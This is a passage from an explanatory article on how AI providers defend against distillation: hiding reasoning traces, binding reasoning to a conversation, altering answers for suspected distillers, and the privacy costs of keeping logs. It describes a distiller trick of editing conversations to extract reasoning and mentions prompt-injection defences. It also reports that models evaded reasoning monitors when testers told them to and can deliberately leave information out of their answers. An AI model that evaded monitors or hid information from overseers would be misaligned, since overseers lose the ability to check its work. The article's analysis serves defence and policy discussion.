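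They think two other defences are more promising. One is to refuse requests in a narrow, dangerous field. Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions reportedly stopped a rival laboratory from copying those skills. The other is to recognise a campaign from many related requests while it is still running. In September they thought providers mostly found such campaigns afterwards. Anthropic's two-hour bans suggest some progress, though a ban doesn't recover the answers a distiller has already collected.

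### Hidden reasoning and the customer's view

Hiding a model's reasoning keeps the exact traces from anyone trying to distill the model, but also from customers. O'Shei argues that people pay for reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an agent is doing. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. A developer who notices early may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something.

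Providers answer that exposing a model's reasoning helps others build dangerous systems. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, warns that models trained on Claude's reasoning can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI says that reasoning can also contain information the model deliberately left out of its answer.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls preserving the ability to monitor reasoning a core goal of its research. The disagreement is therefore about who gets to read the reasoning, not whether it is useful for supervision. The provider can watch for general misbehaviour, but it doesn't know which files a particular customer wanted the agent to leave alone.

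Full access to the model's reasoning wouldn't make customers safe either. The same overview reports that Astra-class models could evade monitors of their reasoning when testers told them to try. A record of the agent's actions is often better evidence, and customers whose own software runs the tools can keep one. But it doesn't include the agent's plan, which might have warned them before the agent acted.

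Some developers also ask an agent to write working notes through a tool so they can follow its progress. EchoCoT used the same kind of tool to extract reasoning, and OpenAI now scans what its models send to tools. A classifier has to distinguish useful progress notes from leaked reasoning. Flagging a useful note harms the developer, while missing leaked reasoning harms the model's provider.

One critic on the Substack weijinresearch suspects that the deeper conflict is commercial, and asks how highly providers rank safety when it conflicts with product design and their business models. Green had warned OpenAI and Anthropic about reusable reasoning blocks before the July campaign. 许 reports that Anthropic says it has since given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. Anthropic admits that doing nothing would have been easier, since distillers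 pay for their usage.

### Tying reasoning to a conversation

Anthropic has adopted the strict binding that Panfilov and colleagues had hesitated to recommend. On its newest models, a reasoning block works only if the customer sends it back with the system prompt, tools and earlier messages unchanged. Otherwise the API returns an error. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every API account. For Fable 5.1 and the Claude 5.5 models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic found the most abuse among new accounts.

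The rule blocks a trick in which a distiller edits the start of a conversation to persuade Claude to print its earlier reasoning. Honest developers who edit a conversation can drop the affected reasoning and carry on, though Claude may then have to redo the work, which uses more tokens. Anthropic's own tool for shortening conversations keeps the recent messages intact.

This rule can conflict with defences against injection. For example, when an agent reads a stranger's email, its developer may want to follow the Rule of Two by removing its tool for sending messages, but changing the list of tools mid-conversation would invalidate the earlier reasoning. Anthropic has a beta feature for adding and removing tools without this problem, but developers have to know about it and update their software.

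Deleting a planted instruction from an earlier message also changes the conversation. Losing the later reasoning is probably good in this case, because the model wrote it after reading the attacker's text, but the deletion still makes the cleaned-up session slower and more expensive.

A separate rule on Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 lets only the account that created a reasoning block, or an account linked to it, use that block. This protects the secrets in published logs and stops a banned distiller from moving saved conversations to a new account. But developers can no longer hand a session with its reasoning intact to someone outside their organisation.

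If the provider instead kept the reasoning on its own servers, it would have a record of any private details in the reasoning. OpenAI's API stores conversations by default, but returns encrypted reasoning to customers who want nothing kept.

A court can also make a company keep data it promised to delete. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order didn't cover business customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store none of their data. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

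### Altered answers and honest customers

When a provider blocks a request, the customer knows that something went wrong and can complain, but a customer who receives a subtly altered answer may put bad code into a product and never learn why. The US agencies recommend altering answers only for suspected distillers, so the harm to legitimate customers depends on how often the suspicion is wrong.

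When extraction attempts are rare, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 honest requests and 10 extraction attempts, and alters its answers to flagged requests. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier flags 100 honest requests and at most 10 attempts, so at least 10 in 11 altered answers go to honest customers. If there were 1,000 attempts and the classifier caught them all, that share would fall to 1 in 11.

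Resellers make this worse because they also carry requests from ordinary people, who may be breaking the provider's rules but aren't copying its model. Even if the provider identifies a reseller's account correctly, spoiling all its answers gives those people bad medical advice or faulty code.

Altered answers may not fool experienced distillers for long. Unlike ordinary customers, the companies named in the advisory reportedly check for such tampering, so they could discard those answers and switch to another account.

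### Logs as a new store of secrets

Defenders need logs of account activity to detect a campaign spread across thousands of accounts, and logs of what an agent read and sent to investigate a leak. But an intruder who gains access to those logs can search them for sensitive data. In January 2025, Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet with no password, containing more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company.

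Sharing records between companies, as the US agencies recommend, creates more copies to protect and could give competitors information about each other's customers. But Anthropic argues that some cooperation is necessary, because a distiller who meets strong defences at one provider can move to another with weaker ones.

Providers can reduce this conflict by keeping different records for different purposes. A provider can spot a new account that immediately uses its full allowance from counts and times alone, without storing anything the customer wrote. To recognise thousands of variations on one prompt, it needs the prompts or a compressed form of them. A provider could keep counts for every account and save text only for accounts whose numbers already look suspicious, but it would miss the early messages of a careful distiller whose numbers look normal.
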